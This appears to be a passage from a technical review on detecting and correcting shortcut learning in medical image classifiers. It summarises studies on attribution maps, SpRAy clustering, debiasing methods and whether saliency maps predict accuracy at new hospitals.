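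The other kind, influence functions, ranks the training images by how much each one affects the error on a given test image. If the test image has a tag, tagged training images rank highest, but the user has to choose a tagged test image first. A common quality score for these rankings, the share of top-ranked images from the same class as the test image, was higher for the spurious networks, which made these defective networks look better.

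### What people do with explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and gave the other group no warning. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
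|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating of spurious models from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, which falls short of rejecting them. Even with a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave these models a 3, and only TCAV lowered the rating to 2. People who saw influential training images gave every model a 3, good or bad.

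Few of these participants were likely to be experts on dog breeds, and doctors might do better with medical images. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 American clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions with image-based explanations raised it by 4.4.

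Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high score for pneumonia. Adding explanations, which were meant to show clinicians when the model was relying on the wrong features, reduced the loss only to 9.1 points, and chance could easily account for that improvement.

### Signs that people overlook

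People may miss a shortcut even when an attribution map contains evidence of it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replaces the human viewer with a second classifier, which receives an explanation and predicts whether the explained network relies on an artifact. The score is this classifier's accuracy, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

The images showed simple computer-generated shapes, and the artifacts were a small square, a stripe and noise across the whole image. Of the 200 networks trained for each artifact, 100 relied on it and 100 did not. A second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and was tested on the remaining 30 of each. With integrated gradients, the score was between 0.72 and 0.83 on flat shapes and between 0.99 and 1.00 on three-dimensional ones.

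The second classifier did well even on artifact-free images from classes that never appeared with the artifact, scoring 0.59 to 0.69 on flat shapes and 0.98 to 1.00 on three-dimensional ones. Yet Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps for the three-dimensional shapes that would alert a person. This agrees with the weak similarity that Adebayo and colleagues measured between the maps of spurious and normal networks on clean X-rays.

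Cardozo and colleagues also found that maps of pure noise had a similarity index of 0.965 on the known-signal measure, where a perfect explanation scored 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues had obtained values near zero for random images, so the index probably depends heavily on how the software prepares the maps. Comparisons within one study are safer than the fixed thresholds for weak or high similarity.

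However, this reply does not solve the developer's problem. The second classifier needed 140 example networks, half of them trained to use the artifact it later had to detect. Anyone who can build those networks already knows which artifact to look for and could add it to some test images instead.

### Sorting thousands of maps

A developer who does not know what to look for can compute maps for a whole dataset and look for groups among them. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) does this. It became known for exposing a classifier that recognised horses by photographers' watermarks. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the procedure:

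1. Compute an LRP map for every image, and perhaps shrink the maps.
2. Calculate the similarity of each pair of maps hᵢ and hⱼ, for example as sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how fast similarity declines with distance. Set the similarity to zero unless the two maps are near neighbours.
3. Put the similarities in a matrix S and their row sums on the diagonal of a matrix D, and find the eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹S that have the smallest eigenvalues. Each map's entries in these eigenvectors become its new coordinates.
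4. Group the maps by these coordinates, or plot them in two dimensions, and have an expert look at the images in each group.

The third step works because it gives maps in the same group similar coordinates. If no map in one group is similar to any map in another, the matrix has one zero eigenvalue per group, with eigenvectors that are constant within each group, so all the maps in a group have the same coordinates. If there are a few weak links between groups, the maps in each group still have nearly the same coordinates.

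An expert is needed to judge unusual clusters because, as Pahde and colleagues point out, they may reflect a rare but medically valid way to reach a diagnosis. An artifact can also be too common to look unusual. In their experiments, the timestamp in pictures of the digestive tract did not always appear as an outlier, and they recommend looking at the network's typical strategies as well as its unusual ones.

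### Why rulers scatter in pixel space

SpRAy on ordinary attribution maps compares the same pixel position in different images, so it works best for artifacts that stay in one place. Suppose each map has only four cells. A ruler in the first cell gives (1, 0, 0, 0), and a ruler in the last cell gives (0, 0, 0, 1). The cosine similarity of these two maps is 0, as if they had nothing in common, although the network relied on the ruler in both images.

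A network channel that responds to ruler markings will respond wherever the ruler is. If one channel detects markings and another detects pigment, the software can take each channel's highest relevance over all positions. Both images then give (1, 0), so their similarity is now 1.

Pahde and colleagues found this pattern in a ResNet50 trained on skin images. They took LRP scores from the third of its four blocks, kept the highest score in each channel and clustered the melanoma images by these values. The images with rulers formed a cluster. When the pixel maps were clustered instead, the same images were spread over the whole plot. Images with the black circle of a microscope, which always surrounds the lesion, formed a cluster both times.

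They also clustered channels that the network uses in similar ways, instead of clustering images. This revealed groups for rulers and for a bluish tint, which has no outline. Once an expert has identified such a group, a CAV fitted to a few examples can rank the remaining images by how strongly they show the artifact. Among images without a ruler or pacemaker label, some of the highest-ranked did contain one, so a developer who relies on existing labels will miss some affected images.

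### Where SpRAy fails, and which corrections helped

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under hard conditions. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, with as few as eight training images in the rarest combination of class and artifact. They wanted to label each image as having the artifact or not, because most correction methods need such labels.

SpRAy's labels were almost perfect for computer-generated squares on a bright or dark background, but much worse for a watermark of varying opacity on photographs of faces. Only six of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one rare group belonged there. On Camelyon17, a set of breast cancer tissue slides in which colour reveals the hospital, accuracy in the two groups of healthy tissue was 71.3% and 64.5%. SpRAy produced no usable labels when the shortcut was a person's sex.

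Other artifacts sometimes interfered with finding the intended one. In one version of the tissue dataset, SpRAy grouped slides by a black bar that appeared only in healthy samples, and the researchers could not find the colour difference they were looking for. They treat this as a failure to label the intended shortcut, but for an audit of unknown artifacts it is closer to a success, because SpRAy found a real correlation that nobody had planned.

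Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on plots. The best layer also depended on the shortcut. Background brightness was clearest in an intermediate layer, while the other shortcuts were usually clearest near the output. The researchers doubt that someone who did not know the shortcut in advance could have found the same settings.

They then compared five corrections. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter each image until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the true class has also changed. If it has not, the classifier must have responded to something irrelevant, and the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. CFKD therefore needs no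 artifact labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four groups, for two medical tasks. In the follicle task, the size of an ovarian follicle is a misleading cue to its growth stage.

| Correction | Follicles, true labels | Follicles, SpRAy labels | Tissue, true labels | Tissue, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| DFR | 82.7 | 76.1 | 81.8 | 77.5 |
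| Group-robust training | 79.2 | 73.5 | 81.0 | 77.0 |
| P-ClArC | 76.6 | 78.3 | 81.5 | 76.5 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.8 | 68.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| CFKD (no labels) | 83.9 | 83.9 | 75.4 | 75.4 |

CFKD had the highest accuracy in six of nine settings, even when the other methods had true labels. But on these tissue slides, it lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. When the other methods used SpRAy's labels instead, most of them lost much of their benefit, and the follicle classifier did worse with RR-ClArC than with no correction.

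Small differences in the table mean little, because the follicle test set has only about 150 images. The teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. An expert would have to judge four altered images for every original, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 images. Bender is one of CFKD's developers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Several patterns for one shortcut

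Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, look for patterns associated with one suspected attribute, such as the hospital or the patient's sex. Their method compares the maps of three networks: the one under audit, a network trained to predict the attribute, and a reference network trained on data in which attribute and diagnosis are unrelated. It divides each map into a grid and ranks the cells by relevance, which gives the lists u, v and w for the three networks. The shortcut score for an image is

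corr(u − û, v − v̂)

where û and v̂ are the best linear predictions of u and v from w. A high score means that the audited network and the attribute network agree about which regions matter, beyond what the reference network can explain.

An earlier method, from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, averaged over the whole dataset before calculating such scores. Achara and colleagues calculate them for each image, find the cells that contribute most, and describe each image as a mixture of eight recurring patterns. In chest X-rays, with sex as the attribute, the shortcut patterns were concentrated around the breast shadow and below the lungs, while those in tissue slides were mostly diffuse.

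The patterns helped find mistakes. When the researchers ranked new images by the error rates of their patterns, the top fifth contained well over a fifth of all errors. They also used the patterns to weaken shortcut regions and strengthen diagnostic regions inside the network. On chest X-rays, this narrowed a vision transformer's accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups from 36.9 to 24.1 percentage points, but hardly changed the gap for a ResNet50.

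Weakening only the shortcut regions was unreliable on skin images and tissue slides. Covering these regions in the tissue slides widened the gap by 8 to 10 points. The researchers suggest that staining, scanner and colour differences are spread across the image and mixed with the diagnostic evidence, so no set of regions contains only the shortcut.

The method needs a named attribute and balanced data for the reference network, so it can find unexpected places but not unexpected attributes. A bright cell in the maps may be one that had little influence on either network, because a cell counts equally towards the shortcut score whether both networks rank it higher than expected or both rank it lower.

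### When the mask is in the wrong place

Even an artifact with a known, fixed location can be hard to outline usefully. For example, the networks of Pahde and colleagues detected the microscope's black circle mainly by its border.

For example, in an image of 224 by 224 pixels with a dark surround outside a circle of radius 100, a mask of the whole dark area covers about 18,800 pixels, or 37% of the image. Suppose the network uses only a ring four pixels wide along the circle's edge, half on the dark side and half on the bright side. The ring covers about 2,500 pixels. If all the relevance is spread evenly over the ring, only about 50% of it falls inside the mask, although the artifact accounts for all of it. The IoU between the ring and the mask is about 0.06.

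A training penalty on the masked area would not affect the half of the ring on the bright side. The same mask could also spoil a removal test. If a developer fills the dark area with a skin colour that does not quite match its surroundings, a round edge remains, and the network may still respond to it. Extending the mask a few pixels past the visible edge and blending the fill would help with both problems.

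### Artifacts without a region

Some artifacts change every pixel. For example, the strength of a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner's magnet, usually 1.5 or 3 tesla, affects the noise and sharpness of the whole image. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) used scans from more than 900 breast cancer patients to test whether networks rely on these differences when deciding whether a single slice through the breast contains a tumour.

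In one experiment, the training and validation images were selected so that every slice with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. The test images came from 150 patients chosen at random. A ResNet-50 reached an accuracy of 0.99 on the validation images but 0.52 on the test images, and a vision transformer reached 0.99 and 0.55. When trained on the same number of randomly chosen patients, the two networks scored 0.77 and 0.81 on the test images. Ten repetitions with different patients gave the same pattern.

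Won and colleagues report that people cannot tell the two kinds of scan apart by eye. Scanner and diagnosis were perfectly linked in their training data, which is rare in real hospitals. Linking diagnosis to patients' ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery in the same way had much less effect, with test accuracies between 0.69 and 0.77. A network does not exploit every correlation in its training data, so whether it uses a suspicious attribute has to be tested.

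Artifact relevance is useless for a signal spread across the whole image, such as brightness or noise. The mask would have to cover the entire image, so the share of relevance inside it would be 100% for every network, before and after debiasing. A map focused on the lesion doesn't rule the signal out either, since the signal is visible there too.

A small example with brightness shows how badly a map can mislead. Take an image with four lesion pixels and four skin pixels. Network A has a gradient of 0.5 on each lesion pixel and −0.5 on each skin pixel. Network B has a gradient of 0.5 on each lesion pixel and 0 on the skin. In a map of absolute gradients, the lesion has 50% of the relevance for A and 100% for B, so B looks better. If a scanner makes every pixel brighter by a small amount c, the score changes by about

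c · Σᵢ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i. This is 0 for A and 2c for B. Network A compares the lesion with the skin around it, which cancels out the scanner's brightness, while B mistakes a brighter scanner for a change in the lesion. Here the sum of the signed gradients is informative and their location is not.

For more complex signals, sensitivity along a CAV can replace artifact relevance, because a CAV needs only image labels such as "3 tesla" or "brightened". Pahde and colleagues used a CAV this way to represent artificially increased brightness in chest X-rays of enlarged hearts. SpRAy had clearly revealed this artifact, but clustering the network's channels had not. However, low sensitivity does not guarantee that the model ignores the artifact, as their results for the vision transformer and the black circle showed.

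Direct tests avoid that problem. A developer can brighten or blur each test image and record how much the score changes, without deciding where the artifact is. Magnetic field strength is harder to test because a simple edit can't turn a 1.5-tesla scan into a 3-tesla scan. The cleanest test would be to scan the same patients on both machines. If that isn't possible, developers can test on images in which scanner and diagnosis are not linked, as Won and colleagues did, provided there is a record of which scanner produced each image.

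## Whether a map on the lesion means clinical reasoning and accuracy at other hospitals

Even if all of a map's relevance falls on the lesion, the map does not show which property of the lesion the classifier used. Doctors diagnose from features such as an uneven border or several colours in one mole, but a map gives only a location. Hair and ink can lie inside the lesion's outline, and a colour cast from the camera changes both the lesion and its surroundings, so a classifier that relies on any of these could still have a map focused on the lesion.

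### Same place, different feature

Suppose the left half of a mole has a darkness of 6 and the right half a darkness of 2. One classifier adds the two values to get a score of 8. Another subtracts the right half from the left, as a crude measure of asymmetry, and gets 4. Both ignore the surrounding skin, so the lesion has 100% of the relevance in both maps. If another hospital's camera makes each half darker by 1, the first score rises to 10 and the second stays at 4. The first classifier may well cause false alarms at that hospital, but we can't predict this from the lesion's share of relevance, because it is the same for both classifiers.

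Relevance outside the lesion can also be legitimate, because the surrounding skin is a natural reference for judging the lesion's colour. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that wider photographs add context by showing this skin but also capture more body hair and clothing. If debiasing moves relevance from the skin to the lesion, the classifier may have lost a shortcut or a useful comparison.

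DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, consider attribution maps poorly suited to skin images because dermatological features often overlap or spread across the whole picture. They instead examined five skin cancer classifiers with counterfactual images, which are altered copies of a photograph that receive a different prediction. For each classifier, they trained image generators to make a more "benign" and a more "malignant" version of each photograph, changing only what affected the classifier's output. In a blinded comparison, two dermatologists independently recorded how the versions differed.

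The classifiers responded to the lesion's pigmentation, as dermatologists do, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. An attribution map could reveal the use of skin texture by showing relevance outside the lesion, but it could not separate colour balance from pigmentation, since both affect the same pixels. Counterfactual images can separate such features, but only those the generator can draw.

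Developers can also build clinical features into the classifier. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) describes a network that predicts named characteristics of a lesion and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma characteristics. A second component helps to locate them, so the user sees both which characteristics the network detected and where. The network could still have learned to predict a characteristic from an artifact that often appears with it.

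### A skin pixel that cancels the lighting

A region can have high relevance without carrying any information about the disease. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) discuss suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the diagnosis but improve predictions by helping remove noise from other variables. They suggest that lighting could play this role in images.

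A two-pixel example shows how this works, using a model from *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023). Let z be 1 for melanoma and −1 for a benign mole, and let n be the lighting, which varies between photographs regardless of the diagnosis.

lesion pixel: x₁ = z + n

skin pixel: x₂ = n

score: x₁ − x₂ = z

The skin pixel alone is useless for diagnosis, but subtracting it from the lesion pixel removes the effect of lighting and makes the score correct every time. For a melanoma with n = 3, the lesion pixel is 4, the skin pixel is 3, and the score is 1. Gradient times input assigns 4 to the lesion and −3 to the skin, so the skin gets 3/7, or 43%, of the absolute relevance.

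Suppose a developer decides that skin should not matter and penalises its relevance until the skin pixel's weight is zero. The lesion then has 100% of the relevance, but the score is z + n. If the lighting follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the sign of this score is correct for only 63% of photographs, down from 100% before the penalty.

In practice, the noise in the two pixels would not be identical. If it has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear classifier weights the pixels in the ratio

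1 : −c·s₁/s₂

The second number is the slope of the best linear prediction of the lesion pixel's noise from the skin pixel, with the sign reversed. With s₁ = 3, s₂ = 1 and c = 0.8, it is −2.4, so a gradient map gives the skin 2.4 times as much relevance as the lesion. Including the skin pixel raises accuracy from 63% to 71%.

Wilming and colleagues derive that, in this model, the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score when the noise is correlated. Haufe and colleagues report the same for LRP. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, had found the problem empirically for most of the methods it tested.

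These scores describe the classifier correctly. Replacing the skin pixel with zero changes the classifier's score for the melanoma from 1 to 4, so the output does depend on that pixel. But it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier treats bright skin as a sign of disease. Similarly, a network might use a hospital tag to correct for that hospital's brighter scanner, which would be the opposite of a shortcut. The rulers and band-aids in debiasing studies are usually different, because they correlate with the diagnosis in the training data. A map cannot distinguish a feature used as a correction from one used as a shortcut.

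Changing the lighting of the whole scene can distinguish them in this example. Both pixels brighten by the same amount and the score stays the same, whereas editing only the skin pixel changes the score. When an artifact affects the image in several places, a removal test should therefore undo all of its effects, as a second photograph without the artifact would.

Another remedy is the pattern method, which scores each pixel by its covariance with the classifier's output, much as the pattern-CAV uses covariance for activations. In the first example, the lesion scores 1 and the skin scores 0. Wilming and colleagues prove that the suppressor scores zero under this method in their linear model, and Haufe and colleagues report newer versions for non-linear models.

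But covariance can make a debiased classifier look as if it still relies on an artifact. If rulers accompany melanoma in the test images, any accurate classifier will give higher scores to images with rulers, even if it ignores the rulers. The pattern method would then assign relevance to the ruler even if debiasing had worked perfectly.

### Testing for asymmetry, border and colour

Comparing images that have the same diagnosis avoids this problem. If melanomas with a ruler get higher scores than melanomas without one, the diagnosis cannot explain the difference. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, apply this idea to clinical features as well as biases. They test whether a feature X and the prediction Ŷ are still statistically dependent once the true diagnosis Y is known:

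X ⊥̸ Ŷ | Y

Dermatologists use the ABCD rule to tell melanomas from moles. It scores a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures (not diameter). Reimers and colleagues calculated asymmetry by flipping the lesion's outline along different axes and checking whether it overlapped with the original. For the border they used 4πA/P², where A is the lesion's area and P its perimeter. This is 1 for a circle and smaller for a ragged outline. They also counted how many of six colours and five structures, such as pigment networks and streaks, each lesion contained.

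They ran three dependence tests on every combination of classifier and feature. One detects only linear relationships, and the other two can also detect non-linear ones. In the table, a feature counts as used if at least two tests were positive. The classifiers were nine versions of a melanoma detector, six versions of a detector for seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth), and an ensemble with eight outputs, one for each type of lesion.

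| Feature | Melanoma detectors (of 9) | Keratosis detectors (of 6) | Ensemble outputs (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Number of colours | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Patient's sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Coloured patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

All nine melanoma detectors used asymmetry and border, which is better evidence of clinical reasoning than a map that highlights the lesion. A map could not have shown that they used asymmetry, because asymmetry is a relation between parts of the lesion, not a region. Of the twelve features in the study, only the coloured patches correspond to a region. But all nine detectors also used the patches and the patient's age, so a classifier can pass a test for clinical features and still rely on shortcuts.

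To check for false positives, Reimers and colleagues included four features that should not matter, such as the lesion's orientation and the image's number in the archive. Only three of 92 combinations were positive by the two-of-three rule (the paper's text counts two). Two of the three involved the image number. Images from the same source have consecutive numbers, so the ensemble may really have been using some sign of the source.

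A positive result does not prove that the classifier uses the feature itself. If larger melanomas are also more asymmetrical, a classifier that responds only to size will seem to use asymmetry. The result for coloured patches has a similar weakness. It comes from the first 10,000 images in the ISIC archive, more than 9,000 of which are from a study of moles in children. The apparent effect of patches could partly be an effect of children's skin or that study's camera. Pasting a patch into an image, as Nauta and colleagues did, removes this ambiguity.

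The test also handles suppressors differently from a map. In the lighting example, the best classifier's score does not vary with the skin pixel among images with the same diagnosis, so the pixel would count as unused. That result correctly indicates that lighting does not sway the classifier's diagnosis, but the classifier still needs the pixel.

The most useful result for a debiased classifier would be that it no longer depends on patches but still depends on asymmetry and border. A yes-or-no table cannot show partial progress, but the linear test also gives the fraction of the variation in scores that a feature explains, which researchers could compare before and after debiasing.

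### Overlap with an expert's mask and accuracy under shift

If relying on the right region made a classifier work elsewhere, networks whose maps match an expert's mask should do better on shifted data, where the training correlation no longer holds. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expected to find this. They trained networks to ignore whatever lay outside a mask, then measured both the maps and the AUC on test images in which they had reversed the shortcut. Besides ordinary training and RRR, they used four methods:

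- **Masked training** shuffles the pixels outside the mask in every training image. The test images are intact.
- **ActDiff** shows the network the intact and the shuffled image and adds the penalty λ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖₂, where o stands for the activations in one layer. The network learns to represent both images in the same way.
- **Adversarial training** has the same aim, but uses a second network that tries to tell the two representations apart.
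- **GradMask** penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask.

To measure overlap, they kept as many of a map's brightest pixels as the mask contained and calculated the IoU between those pixels and the mask. Since both sets are the same size, an IoU of 0.33 means that half of the brightest pixels lie inside the mask. They trained every version with ten random seeds.

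The first task used artificial images containing one or two crosses. In the training images, a small box was always in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. In the test images, these positions were swapped. The ordinary network learned the position of the box and had a validation AUC of about 0, meaning it ranked nearly every pair of images in the wrong order. Networks trained with ActDiff or adversarial training learned to count the crosses. GradMask and RRR were unstable and never reached the best scores, but they stopped the network from relying on the box.

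On these images, the maps were a good guide to how well a network generalised. Across all the trained networks, those whose maps overlapped more with the crosses tended to have a higher AUC. Masked training was an exception, because networks trained this way generalised well even though their maps still highlighted the box.

The second task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two sources, NIH and the PadChest dataset. Of the patients with the condition, 90% came from PadChest in training and 90% came from NIH in the test. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two sources visibly differed. The third task was to detect pneumonia, with boxes drawn around the affected areas as masks. The shortcut was the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the patient, front to back or back to front. The researchers again reversed the 90% link between the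 shortcut and the condition in the test.

The table gives the test AUC and the overlap for two kinds of map, the plain gradient and integrated gradients (IG).

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: IoU, gradient | Heart: IoU, IG | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU, gradient | Pneumonia: IoU, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
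| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

On the pneumonia images, a developer who chose the network by its maps would have chosen poorly. GradMask had the most overlap but an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. ActDiff had the highest AUC, 0.68, although its overlap was lower than the ordinary network's on both kinds of map.

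Overlap and AUC agreed a little better on the heart images. ActDiff and GradMask raised both, but AUC rose by only 0.03 and 0.04, less than the ordinary network's standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds. Masked training had the highest AUC but hardly changed the maps. Across the six rows, the correlation between AUC and overlap, measured with integrated gradients, is about 0.49 for the heart images and −0.12 for pneumonia. Six rows is a small sample, but Viviano and colleagues also found only a weak relationship when they plotted every seed separately.

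The heart task suggests that a better map may help so little because the shortcut can also lie inside the mask. When source and diagnosis were unrelated in training, the ordinary network reached an AUC of 0.93, so the shortcut had lowered it by 0.23. ActDiff raised the share of the map's brightest pixels that fell inside the circle from about 50% to 73%, but recovered only 0.03 of that loss. The circle still contained most of the chest, and Zech and colleagues had found that most regions of an X-ray can reveal the hospital. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot remove a shortcut inside the mask.

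Maps could also improve when there was no link between source and diagnosis for the classifier to exploit. In that setting, GradMask raised the overlap from 0.42 to 0.48, while the AUC went from 0.93 to 0.94.

Some features of the experiment weaken its conclusion. On the pneumonia images, only 4% to 15% of the brightest pixels in the IG maps fell on the lesion, which left little room for a relationship to appear. The results are also a poor test of RRR, because the search for good settings ended at the weakest penalty in its range on both biased X-ray tasks. The datasets were small and the shifts extreme, and Viviano and colleagues call for tests in other settings before anyone concludes that there is no relationship.

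They had also chosen the settings using validation images in which the shortcut was reversed, which developers who don't know about a shortcut wouldn't have. When the validation set had the same bias as the training set and the penalties had a fixed strength, every network scored below 0.5 on the pneumonia test, including the ordinary one (0.37). On the heart images, masked training (0.78) and GradMask (0.74) still did better than ordinary training (0.64).

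These results show that the amount of overlap is a poor measure of how much better a debiased network will perform elsewhere. Steering a network away from the background can still help. The ISNet, which does so with LRP, clearly improved on outside X-rays, while group-robust training improved results on only some outside skin datasets.

### Maps and errors at new hospitals

Real hospitals differ in many ways at once, and their differences are rarely as extreme as a reversed correlation. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested maps under these conditions. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on NIH chest X-rays, then tested both on X-rays from other NIH patients, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, covering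 up to twelve possible findings per X-ray.

The maps located disease much less reliably than radiologists did. For 520 findings at Stanford, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the expert's outline in 57.5% of cases for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists who marked a single point for each finding were inside the outline in 88.8%. Accuracy also varied greatly between findings. DenseNet-121's peak fell inside the outline in 96.4% of cases of enlarged heart at NIH, but in only 5.3% of cases of thickened lung lining in Hanoi. The heart is easier to locate because it is large and near the centre of the image.

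Grad-CAM is coarse and may be inaccurate, so a map that misses the lesion does not prove that the classifier used something other than the disease. For example, the transformer scored low, but its Grad-CAM maps agreed poorly with its LIME and SHAP maps, which agreed fairly well with each other.

Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether maps can help identify individual wrong predictions. They compared enrichment (relevance relative to area) for the whole chest with the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the decision threshold. The table gives each measure's AUC for separating DenseNet-121's correct findings from its false positives. The last row gives the effect of adding enrichment to an error detector that already used confidence and the agreement between the model's predictions on the original and mirrored images. They had fitted this detector at NIH.

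| Measure | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Change from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

Enrichment was no better than chance at two of the three sites. For both models and all sites, the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment to the detector. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings that DenseNet-121 reported were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%.

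Adding enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi because the relation between enrichment and correctness was reversed there. At NIH, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, after allowing for confidence, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error, but in Hanoi such predictions were more often right. Much of this reversal probably came from a different mix of findings. Refitting the detector with local labels corrected the sign but still gave no clear gain for reported findings. It did help detect missed findings, with gains of 0.030 and 0.052 for the two models at Stanford.

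These numbers do not carry over directly to a comparison between a vanilla and a debiased model, because neither network had been debiased and the study judged single predictions. A measure too noisy to identify one wrong prediction could still reveal a difference between two models when averaged over thousands of images. The region was also the whole chest, so a map that highlighted the wrong part of the lung would have counted as plausible. A mask of the disease itself might have been more informative, but such a mask is not available for a new patient.

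The finding that wrong predictions had maps as plausible as correct ones does apply to debiased classifiers. DenseNet-121's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false findings at every site. If debiasing moves relevance from the edge of an X-ray to the chest, the new map resembles the maps of both correct and false findings. The reversal in Hanoi is also relevant, because it shows that a relation between maps and accuracy at the training hospital may not hold elsewhere.

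The study also compares two models, although they differ in architecture rather than debiasing. DenseNet-121's hit rate at Stanford was about 19 percentage points higher than the transformer's, but its average AUC there was only slightly higher (0.824 against 0.803, with overlapping confidence intervals). In Hanoi the AUCs were 0.893 and 0.886. Part of the gap in hit rates must be due to Grad-CAM's problems with transformers, so two models' maps can differ greatly even when their accuracy differs only slightly.

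Some failures at a new hospital come from the decision threshold, which attribution maps of the model's score do not reflect. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 still separated X-rays with oedema (fluid in the lungs) from those without it well (AUC 0.83). But with the decision threshold chosen at NIH, the share of oedema cases it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%.
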